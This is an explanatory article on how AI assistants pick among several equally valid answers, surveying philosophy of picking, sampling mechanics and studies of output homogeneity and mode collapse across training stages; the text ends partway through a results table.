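# How AI assistants should choose among several equally valid answers

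## What does it mean for several answers to be equally valid?

Some requests to an AI assistant have one correct answer. For example, ten miles is about sixteen kilometres. Many other requests have a large number of good answers and no best one. If someone types "suggest a film for tonight", hundreds of films would do, but the assistant still has to choose what to suggest.

An assistant could give its default, the answer it gives when it has no information about the person's tastes. It could vary its answer between conversations, so that one person gets a thriller and another a comedy. It could offer a menu of alternatives in one response. Or it could first ask a question, such as whether the person is in the mood for something light. Which of these serves people best depends partly on why the request has several good answers.

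An answer is valid if it meets everything the request asks for. Two valid answers are equally valid when nothing the assistant knows, from the request or otherwise, ranks one above the other. New information can therefore change whether two answers are equally valid. If someone asks for a film to watch, *Alien* and *Paddington 2* are equally valid suggestions until the person mentions that a six-year-old will be watching. Equally valid answers need not be equally good, since the person may well enjoy one film far more than the other even though the assistant can't tell which.

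### Five kinds of request

Oak, birch and baobab are equally valid answers to "Name a tree" because each satisfies the request and the person presumably does not mind which one they get. Real users send requests like this, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists one for a sentence whose last word is "apple". Models do not choose evenly among the valid answers. Of the 105 models in *The One-Word Census* (2026), even the one with the most surprising answers gave the same answer as at least one other model about two thirds of the time.

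Choosing a film is different because the person does care which one they get. Some films would suit them better than others that evening, but the assistant doesn't know which. Popularity helps a little, since a stranger is more likely to enjoy a widely liked film, but it hardly separates the hundred best-liked films from one another. Naming a baby is the same kind of choice, but it matters far more.

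An assistant can find it impossible to distinguish someone who has no preference from someone whose preference it doesn't know. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that a system should try to tell them apart. Their example is a home assistant that decides unprompted whether to do things like close the blinds. If it is uncertain because it has little data about the person, a question is worth the interruption. If it has watched the person for a long time and their choices still vary, more questions will not make its predictions steadier, and it might as well rotate among acceptable options or take the one that is easiest to undo. The paper proposes this approach without testing it experimentally, and the approach suits systems with a long record of one household. An assistant starting a new conversation has no such record, so it often cannot know whether the person has a preference.

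Other requests have answers that depend on contested values, such as "Is the death penalty ever justified?" People who have thought hard about this disagree, and each side tends to believe the other is mistaken, whereas few people would call a preference for comedies mistaken. Calling the answers equally valid here means only that the request gives the assistant no basis for ranking them; one of them may still be true. Much of the work on "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make AI serve people with differing values, concerns this case. Proposals include showing several reasonable views at once, adopting a particular view on request, and matching the spread of views in a population.

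A request can also have several good answers simply because it is ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answer Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. Each reading has one right answer, and the person knows which reading they meant, so one short clarifying question settles the matter. A question about film tastes usually can't do that, because people often find out what they want to watch by looking at the options.

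Finally, a question can have one right answer that the model cannot reliably give. In one query that Jiang and colleagues sorted, a user asked for the number of atoms in 6.71 grams of sulfur (about 1.26 × 10²³). A model that cannot do this calculation reliably may give a different number each time, which looks much like suggesting a different film each time. But only one number is correct, so varied answers to the sulfur question mean that some people get a wrong one.

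Choosing at random can lower accuracy when only one answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60%, a second 30% and a third 10%, and these figures match each answer's real chance of being correct. An assistant that always gives the most probable answer is right 60% of the time, while one that draws its answers at those rates is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Drawing films at random from a set of equally valid ones causes no such loss. The assistant can better handle the sulfur question by calculating or searching for the answer or, if it can do neither, by saying it is unsure.

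Anyone who wants to measure or increase variety has to sort requests first. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of tasks in which each category has its own standard for what counts as a different answer. Two poems on different themes differ in a way that matters to the reader, but two wordings of the same atom count do not. Automated judges that used the taxonomy agreed closely with human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a measure based on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) and 0.67 for one based on vocabulary. The taxonomy also guards against using a method that raises variety for every task, including arithmetic.

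### Selecting without a reason

Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone can act rationally when the options are equally good. If acting rationally means acting on reasons, then a rational agent with no more reason to take one option than another seems to be stuck. The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, which starves exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. Leibniz accepted part of the conclusion, writing that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

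In their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing. People choose when they take an alternative because they prefer it. When they prefer none of the alternatives over the others, they can only pick. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes this definition in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing* and credits the paper with a deep influence on work in behavioural science and public policy.

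Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, illustrates picking with a bowl of candies. Someone offers you the bowl, and the candies all look identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a good reason to take a candy, but no reason for or against any particular one. If you held out for such a reason, you would go without, which is the one outcome you rank lower. Your reason therefore applies to the set of candies, and you can take one of them without the further reason that the ass mistakenly demands.

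An assistant asked to "name a tree" is in the same position as the person with the bowl, because nothing in the request supports one answer over another. Whether a language model has preferences of its own matters little here, since equal validity depends on the request.

The film example is harder to fit. Once the assistant has narrowed the options to films it cannot rank, it can only pick one, but the person who will watch it is not indifferent and would have chosen. Ullmann-Margalit points out that the balance of reasons defines picking, and that some cases of it are far from trivial. One would be an assistant naming a baby for parents who had told it nothing about themselves.

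The candy bowl argument justifies a single pick, but it doesn't settle what to do over a million picks. Someone who always takes the leftmost candy is not irrational, and neither is an assistant that always answers "oak". Any objection to giving the same answer every time has to rest on something else, such as the effect of a great many people receiving it. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) treats picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as separate ways to decide when reasons run out. A fixed default is a pick, varying the answer by chance is randomizing, and handing the person a question or a menu looks more like deferring. Stone also observes that all behaviour has causes, even where it has no reasons. For example, the model's training caused it to answer "oak", but nothing in the request justified that answer over "birch".

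### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which takes some text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up the model's output distribution, and the most probable answer is the mode.

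A person who asks once sees one draw from this distribution, so nobody can tell from a single conversation whether an assistant has a fixed default or varies its answers. To find out, someone would have to ask the same question repeatedly or compare the answers many users received.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature *T*, the software takes each token's probability *p* at temperature 1, raises it to the power 1/*T*, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model's answers to "name a tree" were a single token each, with the probabilities in the middle column below.

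| Answer | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 83% | 60% | 43% |
| maple | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| birch | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| yew | 1% | 5% | 12% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the answer becomes "oak" every time. Raising it spreads the answers out but never changes their order, and it does little to even out a very lopsided distribution. If "oak" began at 99% and "maple" at 1%, temperature 2 would still produce "oak" 91% of the time. High temperatures also raise the odds of poor tokens along with good ones, so a long answer can become incoherent. One common safeguard is top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. With a total of 90%, the model in the middle column could still answer "birch" but never "yew".

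Training determines the probabilities that temperature then reshapes. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model can continue a film review convincingly, but it may respond to a request for a film with a list of further requests, because such text sometimes continues that way. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, many written by people. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better.

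Preference tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the judgements to score answers, then adjust the assistant towards answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. Both methods depend on someone having marked one answer as better, but a person comparing two equally valid answers, such as "oak" and "birch", may have no basis for preferring either.

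### How often people make such requests

The best available count comes from Jiang and colleagues, who built a collection called Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a public archive of about a million real conversations with chatbots. From the messages sent to GPT-4 models, they kept the 37,426 that were in English, free of toxic content and between 15 and 200 characters long. They then instructed GPT-4o to set aside greetings and gibberish and to judge whether each remaining query could have "diverse, equally valid alternative responses" or had a single optimal one. It classified 26,070 queries as open-ended, about 70% of the filtered messages, and 8,817 as closed.

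GPT-4o also labelled the open-ended queries by type, using six categories that the researchers drew up by hand from about a hundred examples. They report shares only by subcategory for four of the six categories.

| Category | Share of open-ended queries |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| Brainstorming and ideation | 15.2% |
| Open-ended questions | analytical and interpretive 22.6%; speculative and hypothetical 22.2%; abstract conceptual 10.0%; philosophical 3.5%; ambiguous everyday 2.6% |
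| Alternative perspectives | controversial 2.5%; value-laden 2.3% |
| Alternative styles | writing genres 38.5%; communication styles 3.2% |
| Information-seeking | concept explanations 23.6%; skill development 23.5%; problem solving 19.3%; recommendations 11.0%; personal advice 4.1%; decision support 2.2% |

A query can carry several labels, so the shares add up to well over 100%. The controversial and value-laden questions that dominate public argument about AI's opinions together make up less than 5% of the queries. Requests for recommendations, such as the film request, are more than twice as common, and creative writing requests are far more common than either.

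Because a model sorted the queries, the researchers had people check some of the results. They recruited 86 participants online and had three of them review each of 100 queries that the model had labeled open-ended. For 89% of these queries, a majority of the three agreed with the label. If that rate held for every query labeled open-ended, the open-ended share of the filtered messages would drop from 70% to about 62%. The check did not cover queries labeled closed, so it did not measure how many of those were actually open-ended. Agreement with GPT-4o's category labels was lower, at 74.7%.

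People also disagreed about how many reasonable answers a query had. They chose "more than 20" in about 35% of their ratings and "fewer than 3" in 19%, and one query received one rating of "fewer than 3" and two of "more than 20".

The split between open-ended and closed requests does not exactly match the split between requests with several equally valid answers and those without, either. The open-ended pile includes "Is there life on other planets?", which has one right answer that nobody knows yet. It also includes requests for short essays on settled topics, such as how stress affects the body, where the wording can vary freely but most of the content cannot. A request for an email thanking a colleague for her quick reply went into the closed pile, although different people would write it differently. Messages also had to be under 200 characters, which left little room for the writer's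 tastes or circumstances, so the collection probably overstates how often assistants have no such information to guide their choice.

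## How alike are the answers that assistants give?

Researchers have measured two kinds of similarity: one assistant can give a person the same answer every time they ask, and different assistants can give the same answer as each other. Both frustrate people who ask again or try a second assistant in the hope of a new idea. Similarity between assistants also means that a very large number of people may receive the same suggestion.

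### One-word answers

One-word answers give the clearest measure of similarity, because two answers are either the same word or they aren't. For *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Ninety-five prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree", and the other was "Pick a word". All asked for a one-word reply. Parikh sent each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually place before a conversation).

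When the models were asked for a tree, 95% of their answers were "oak". "Hammer" had the same share of the answers for tools, and "rose" had 92% for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word accounted for 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common one, "honesty", made up only 23%. When the models could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

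How common a word is in English does not fully explain why models favour it. Models gave 122 different words in reply to "Pick a word", and "serendipity" is the 113th most common of these in English text. The models' favourite answer was also the most common word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models drew from those answers in proportion to how common each word is, their favourites would make up 12% of answers on average, but the actual average was 63%.

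The instruction to use one word doesn't create the agreement either. When Parikh removed the instruction and recorded the first tree each reply settled on, oak still made up 95% of the answers. The instruction does change some answers that are names. Models limited to one word named Picasso as their painter 59% of the time, but when allowed more words they most often chose Vincent van Gogh.

To compare one model with another, Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unlikely the answer is, judging by what all the other models said:

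surprisal = −log₂ [(*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

Here *n* is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and *V* is the number of different answers in the category. Adding one to *n* keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely.

For example, "serendipity" was 372 of the 816 answers to "Pick a word". If one model gave it all eight times, the other models gave it in 364 of their 808 answers, so each of that model's answers scores −log₂(365/930), or about 1.35 bits. A word that no other model gave would score log₂(930), or about 9.9 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers in every category.

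When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Tesla accounted for 95% of the answers that named an inventor other than Edison, and mustard for 91% of those that named a condiment other than ketchup. Even requests for an unusual fruit mostly produced durian or rambutan. Someone who wants an alternative to the usual answer may therefore get the same one from several assistants.

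### Are people any more varied?

Oak also came first for 31% of people, a much smaller share than among the models. This figure comes from "category norms", which psychologists have long collected by asking people to list the members of a category. Such lists exist for 20 of Parikh's categories, and Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item each person listed. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

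The two exceptions were occupations and countries. Asked for an occupation, about a third of both the people and the models answered "doctor". Asked for a country, 66% of people named their own, the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

These figures count each model up to eight times and each person only once, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer then got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The models' votes were about as spread out as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, while people's were as spread out as if split evenly among 8.9.

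Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one person had also given. But the models almost never gave several answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of people named, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

The comparison is loose because the people listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models gave one. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, which raises the models' average. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

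### Differences between models

The models' overall scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Most of the leading developers' main assistants scored near the low end, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1.13 and Grok 4.5 at 1.17. Models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned for a particular persona averaged 2.50. Small and obscure models therefore don't explain the agreement. The 87 models from major developers answered "serendipity" 49% of the time, compared with 28% for the remaining 18.

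A model can score high either because its default answers are unusual or because its answers vary widely between runs. Claude Fable 5 has unusual defaults. It named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2 has conventional defaults but a wide output distribution. It scored 3.04 bits at temperature 1, but only 0.94, the lowest of any model, when Parikh reran the prompts at temperature zero. Someone who gets gouda every time sees no more variety than someone who gets cheddar every time, so Fable 5's unusual defaults add variety only across a population in which other people use other assistants.

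Newer releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have tended to give more conventional answers. GPT's score, for example, fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models followed the same trend until the fifth generation, when some became less conventional again, such as Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. But these sequences mix large models with small, fast ones. When Parikh compared large models only with large ones and small only with small, the overall trend across the six biggest developers was too weak to distinguish from chance. Scores can also differ widely between releases built on the same base model. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 and its later V3.2 scored 3.23.

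Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Parikh tested 25 models that let users switch this reasoning off, and found that most gave more conventional answers with it on. The models averaged 1.54 bits with their normal settings and 2.10 without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional with their normal settings. The 0.56-bit difference means that an answer given with reasoning was typically about one and a half times as likely among the other models' answers.

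### Similarity between longer answers

Matching words exactly doesn't work for longer answers, since two assistants can write poems about the same idea with hardly a line in common. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared the answers' embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. Texts with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions.

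The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.8. Because similarity describes an angle, a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas.

Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of the open-ended queries they had collected from real conversations. They had each model answer each query 50 times, at temperature 1 with top-p sampling at 90%, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of a model's answers to the same query. The main results cover 25 models. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Answers to unrelated queries had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

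Answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other as answers from the same model. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of iPhone cases.

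The best-known example in the paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 answers from each of the 25 models and reported that the answers formed just two clusters. In the larger cluster, time was a river, and in the smaller, it was a weaver.

### How high is a similarity of 0.8?

Any two sensible answers to the same query will share a topic and some vocabulary, and often a format, so we need to know how similar they would be if they had nothing else in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to unrelated queries are too easy a comparison. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air will look different because their topics differ.

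The critics proposed a harder comparison, using pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They looked for such pairs in the data that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models. In one method, an AI model sorted the answers by main idea. In the other, an algorithm grouped answers whose embeddings were close together.

| Pairs of answers to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
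|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by an AI model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the top row come from a test with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues got figures at least as high with their ordinary settings.

Many pairs of answers with different ideas have a similarity above 0.8, so a similarity that high doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. But the pairs in the top row exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs do. This difference is evidence of real repetition, though of less repetition than the comparison with unrelated queries suggested.

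Even in the harder comparison, models wrote all the answers, so a writing style that models share could make different ideas look closer than they would in human writing. Human answers to the same queries would help settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and left them out.

The critics also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. In the data from the original 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. The critics dispute the description of two clusters, but in their own counts one idea dominates and the others, such as fires, trains and glaciers, are rare.

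Of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, food and the Internet, time produced the least variety within individual models. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and these counts don't show whether people would use it less often than models do.

Much of the variety came from responses that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. There were 132 such responses out of 750, and five of the 15 models produced most of them. Of the 37 different comparisons in the sample, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 responses that gave one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Models evidently can produce the rarer comparisons, but in this sample they rarely chose one when giving a single answer.

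Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is harder to interpret. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each query, found the 50 most similar, and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if the models were completely interchangeable, about 22 would appear. The observed average falls between these two numbers, and it is hard to say more without data on 25 varied writers.

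In October 2026 Jiang and colleagues reworded their paper but kept the measurements. They now describe "two visually prominent regions" in the plot of time metaphors, and they acknowledge that the unrelated queries are "not a matched baseline". They had concluded that the remedy needed to come from training, but they now call training "another crucial component".

### Facts about a topic

Two accurate accounts of the Berlin Wall can include different facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of facts varies in AI models' answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, which included general subjects, such as nuclear weapons, as well as events and public figures from 12 countries. They phrased the request in 200 ways for each topic and collected 1.7 million responses. Another model split the responses into 70 million claims, and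 software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

To summarize the result, they used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is one group's share of all claims, and the sum runs over all groups. If a model made 100 different claims equally often, its diversity would be 100. Uneven shares lower the diversity. Two claims made equally often give a diversity of 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total, the diversity is about 1.4.

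Every model scored below an ordinary web search, for which the researchers used up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. In its press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen described GPT-5 as "18.7 per cent less varied", but by the paper's numbers it was about 16% less varied than search. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers used only some of the pages a search could find.

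Models did better with retrieval-augmented generation, which gives them passages from web pages to draw on. It raised their estimated average from about 940 to about 1,600. Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues could check, the models reflected English-language Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language. The researchers had asked all their questions in English.

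Newer models produced more varied claims in every family except Qwen, while in the one-word results GPT models became more conventional over time. These findings are compatible, because a model can learn to bring more facts into an essay and still name an oak when asked for a tree. The claims study stops at GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so it can't show whether the newest models have caught up with search.

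A high diversity score isn't always good for the reader. Wright and colleagues didn't check which claims were true, so a mistake raises the score just as a neglected fact does. The comparison uses 40 web pages and 200 chatbot answers about each topic, so it describes the range of information that a large group of users would encounter between them, rather than what one person would read.

### Counting only good answers

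A model's answers can be extremely varied and still be nonsense. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety is useful only among answers of adequate quality, and they call such variety "effective semantic diversity". They first tested it on 108 programming tasks, each of which described a program's input and let the model decide what the program should do with it.

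Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on a set of tests. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

Preference-tuned models scored higher than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning because more of their programs worked. But among working programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the models with only supervised fine-tuning.

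A preference-tuned model can repeat itself more than a fine-tuned model and still produce more distinct working programs for its user to choose from. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The fine-tuned model produces 10 that work, all of them different. The preference-tuned model produces 28 that work, but half are repeats, which leaves 14 different ones.

The researchers found much the same with 100 creative writing prompts, using an AI judge to rate the stories' quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models wrote stories that were more alike, but they scored higher for diversity once the score took quality into account.

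These results are a good reason not to measure variety alone when comparing a weak model with a strong one. They are less reassuring about current assistants answering easy requests. In Parikh's survey, 99.5% of the replies contained a usable answer, so better quality could hardly make up for repetition. For easy requests, the relevant comparison is among valid answers, and Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates among those.

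An earlier paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024), argued that training had moved variety into individual responses. It compared the base and chat versions of a small Llama 2 model, released in 2023, on 434 short questions about controversial subjects. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's averaged 412. When the chat model answered the same question twice, an average of 36% of the different words used in either answer appeared in both, compared with 17% for the base model.

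However, the chat model's longer answers covered more. They presented both sides far more often than the base model's answers, which usually argued for either yes or no. The researchers also had GPT-4 look for information that appeared only in the base model's answers, and most of it was unhelpful.

They concluded that the model had moved from distributional pluralism, which spreads different views over many responses, towards Overton pluralism, which presents the reasonable views together in one response. Both terms come from work on pluralistic alignment.

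For a contested question, one response that explains both sides may well be better than one that picks a side at random. But that doesn't help when the person wants a single tree, or when the assistant suggests only one film. The length of the answers also can't explain all of the similarity. When Lake and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same controversial questions, its answers averaged just 98 words but overlapped even more, at 0.45.

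### What each measure can show

Different measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model suggests the same film 6 times out of 10 and four other films once each, while another divides its 10 suggestions equally between two films. The first model gives a larger share of its suggestions to a single film, 60% against 50%, but it is also more varied by Hill–Shannon diversity, scoring 3.4 against 2. The top film's share matters more to someone worried about one film crowding out the rest, and the diversity score matters more to someone who keeps asking for another suggestion.

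Answers can also differ more in wording than in meaning, or the reverse. In its conference abstract, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* calls for separate measures of the two.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, in *The One-Word Census* | How many people would get the same answer | How varied the remaining answers are |
| Surprisal, also in the census | How conventional a model is beside other models | Whether the model varies its own answers |
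| Embedding similarity, from Jiang and colleagues | Roughly how close two texts of any length are | Whether they share an idea |
| Main ideas labelled by an AI model, from Schaeffer and colleagues | How often an idea recurs in different words | Whether people would sort the ideas the same way |
| Hill–Shannon diversity of claims, from Wright and colleagues | The range of facts across many responses | What one reader sees, or which claims are true |
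| Effective semantic diversity, from Shypula and colleagues | How many different usable answers a batch contains | Whether a higher score comes from quality or variety |
| Word overlap, from Lake and colleagues | Repeated wording | The same idea in different words |

None of these studies gave the models any information about the person asking. The results therefore don't show how much the answers would differ between two people whose assistants could draw on months of past conversations.

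## At which stage of training do the answers narrow, and why?

A base model can respond to a request for a tree in many ways, while the assistant built from it nearly always answers "oak". During post-training, the model's output distribution concentrates on a few answers, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. Early reports attributed this to RLHF. Researchers later measured the same models after each stage of training and found that much of the narrowing happened earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when models tend to settle on answers that the base model already favoured.

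### The early reports and their correction

The first well-known account was *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022). Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, the base model. The post-trained model put far more of its probability on a few outputs, even when asked for a random number. In the post's original title, Janus described the collapse as "due to RLHF".

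But OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. Janus explained in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had instead used the same human feedback data for a form of SFT, in which the model imitated human-written demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given top marks. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied outputs than their base models.

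Robert Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF helped models cope with unfamiliar inputs but made their answers more alike, both when one prompt was repeated and across different prompts. Later work has changed the estimate of how much narrowing happens before preference tuning begins, but it has not overturned this result.

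### Scores after each stage

Most companies release only the finished assistant. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of its models saved after each training stage. Its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL). The RL rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct, rather than people's preferences.

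For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh gave these checkpoints the same 96 prompts as the finished assistants, 20 times each. The table shows each checkpoint's average surprisal in bits. Lower surprisal means a checkpoint's answers are closer to those of the 105 assistants.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
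| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall in the largest model. The share of its answers that matched the assistants' favourite rose from 23% to 54% during SFT and ended at 57%. Its own answers also became less varied during SFT. Tülu 3 also changed most during SFT, but DPO and RL then reversed a small part of that change.

These figures overstate how much SFT narrows a model's choices, because some of the drop at SFT comes from the model learning to answer the question. A base model may respond to "Name a tree" with something that is not a tree, which counts as a very surprising answer.

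### What the base model already prefers

Parikh avoided this problem by reading the models' probabilities directly. For each category, Parikh took the assistants' six or so most common answers and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the assistants' single most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

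For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability among the six or so candidates rose from 44% to 58%. In most categories, SFT only strengthened a ranking the model already had, such as its preference for "oak".

An experiment with metaphors also supports this. For *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples of instructions and responses, plus 30 examples of how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five topics they planned to test or the images they expected to see. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite image for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Only its metaphors for hope varied more.

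They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples, each paired with the instruction they would later use as the test prompt. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. The model had never produced food images, and it did not pick them up at all from this training. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

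Fortier and colleagues' follow-up contradicts their conclusion that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time five to seven times in the training data, the model learned it. Those copies were a small share of the roughly one thousand examples, and commercial training sets may well repeat some answers far more often.

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. Each task was introduced in 100 ways, from a playful drum roll to a formal calculation. The base models' favourite numbers depended heavily on the wording, so the same model might favour 7 after one introduction and 1 after another.

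After SFT, all 100 introductions led to nearly the same distribution regardless of wording, and it closely resembled one that the base model had already produced for one of them. DPO and RL then moved more probability onto that distribution's main answers. By the end of training, OLMo 2 gave those answers about 1.43 times as much probability as its base model had, and Tülu 3 about 1.28 times. The pattern was less clear when the numbers ranged up to 500.

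The researchers looked for the closest match among 100 base distributions, so they were likely to find some resemblance. But they also found that a distribution from one model's base version could predict where the other model would settle, even though Tülu 3 starts from Llama and OLMo 2 from its own base model. This may help explain why assistants from different developers agree.

"Serendipity" is harder to trace to the base model. Parikh asked each OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoint about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never picked "serendipity", so the word's probability was unlikely to be above about 1.5%. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The later stages made this favourite of the assistants less common, reducing it to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL.

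### Why studies blame different stages

Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the sameness of a model's repeated answers to preference tuning. Other studies have traced repetitive storytelling to DPO and a loss of variety in reasoning to SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method, and they compared three lines of models trained from the OLMo 3 7B base model.

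The "Think" line learned to reason at length by imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The "Instruct" line learned to answer directly from a broader mixture of sources. Both then went through DPO and RL. The "RL-Zero" line skipped SFT and DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to fiction, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the diversity left at each point as a percentage of the base model's.

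| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
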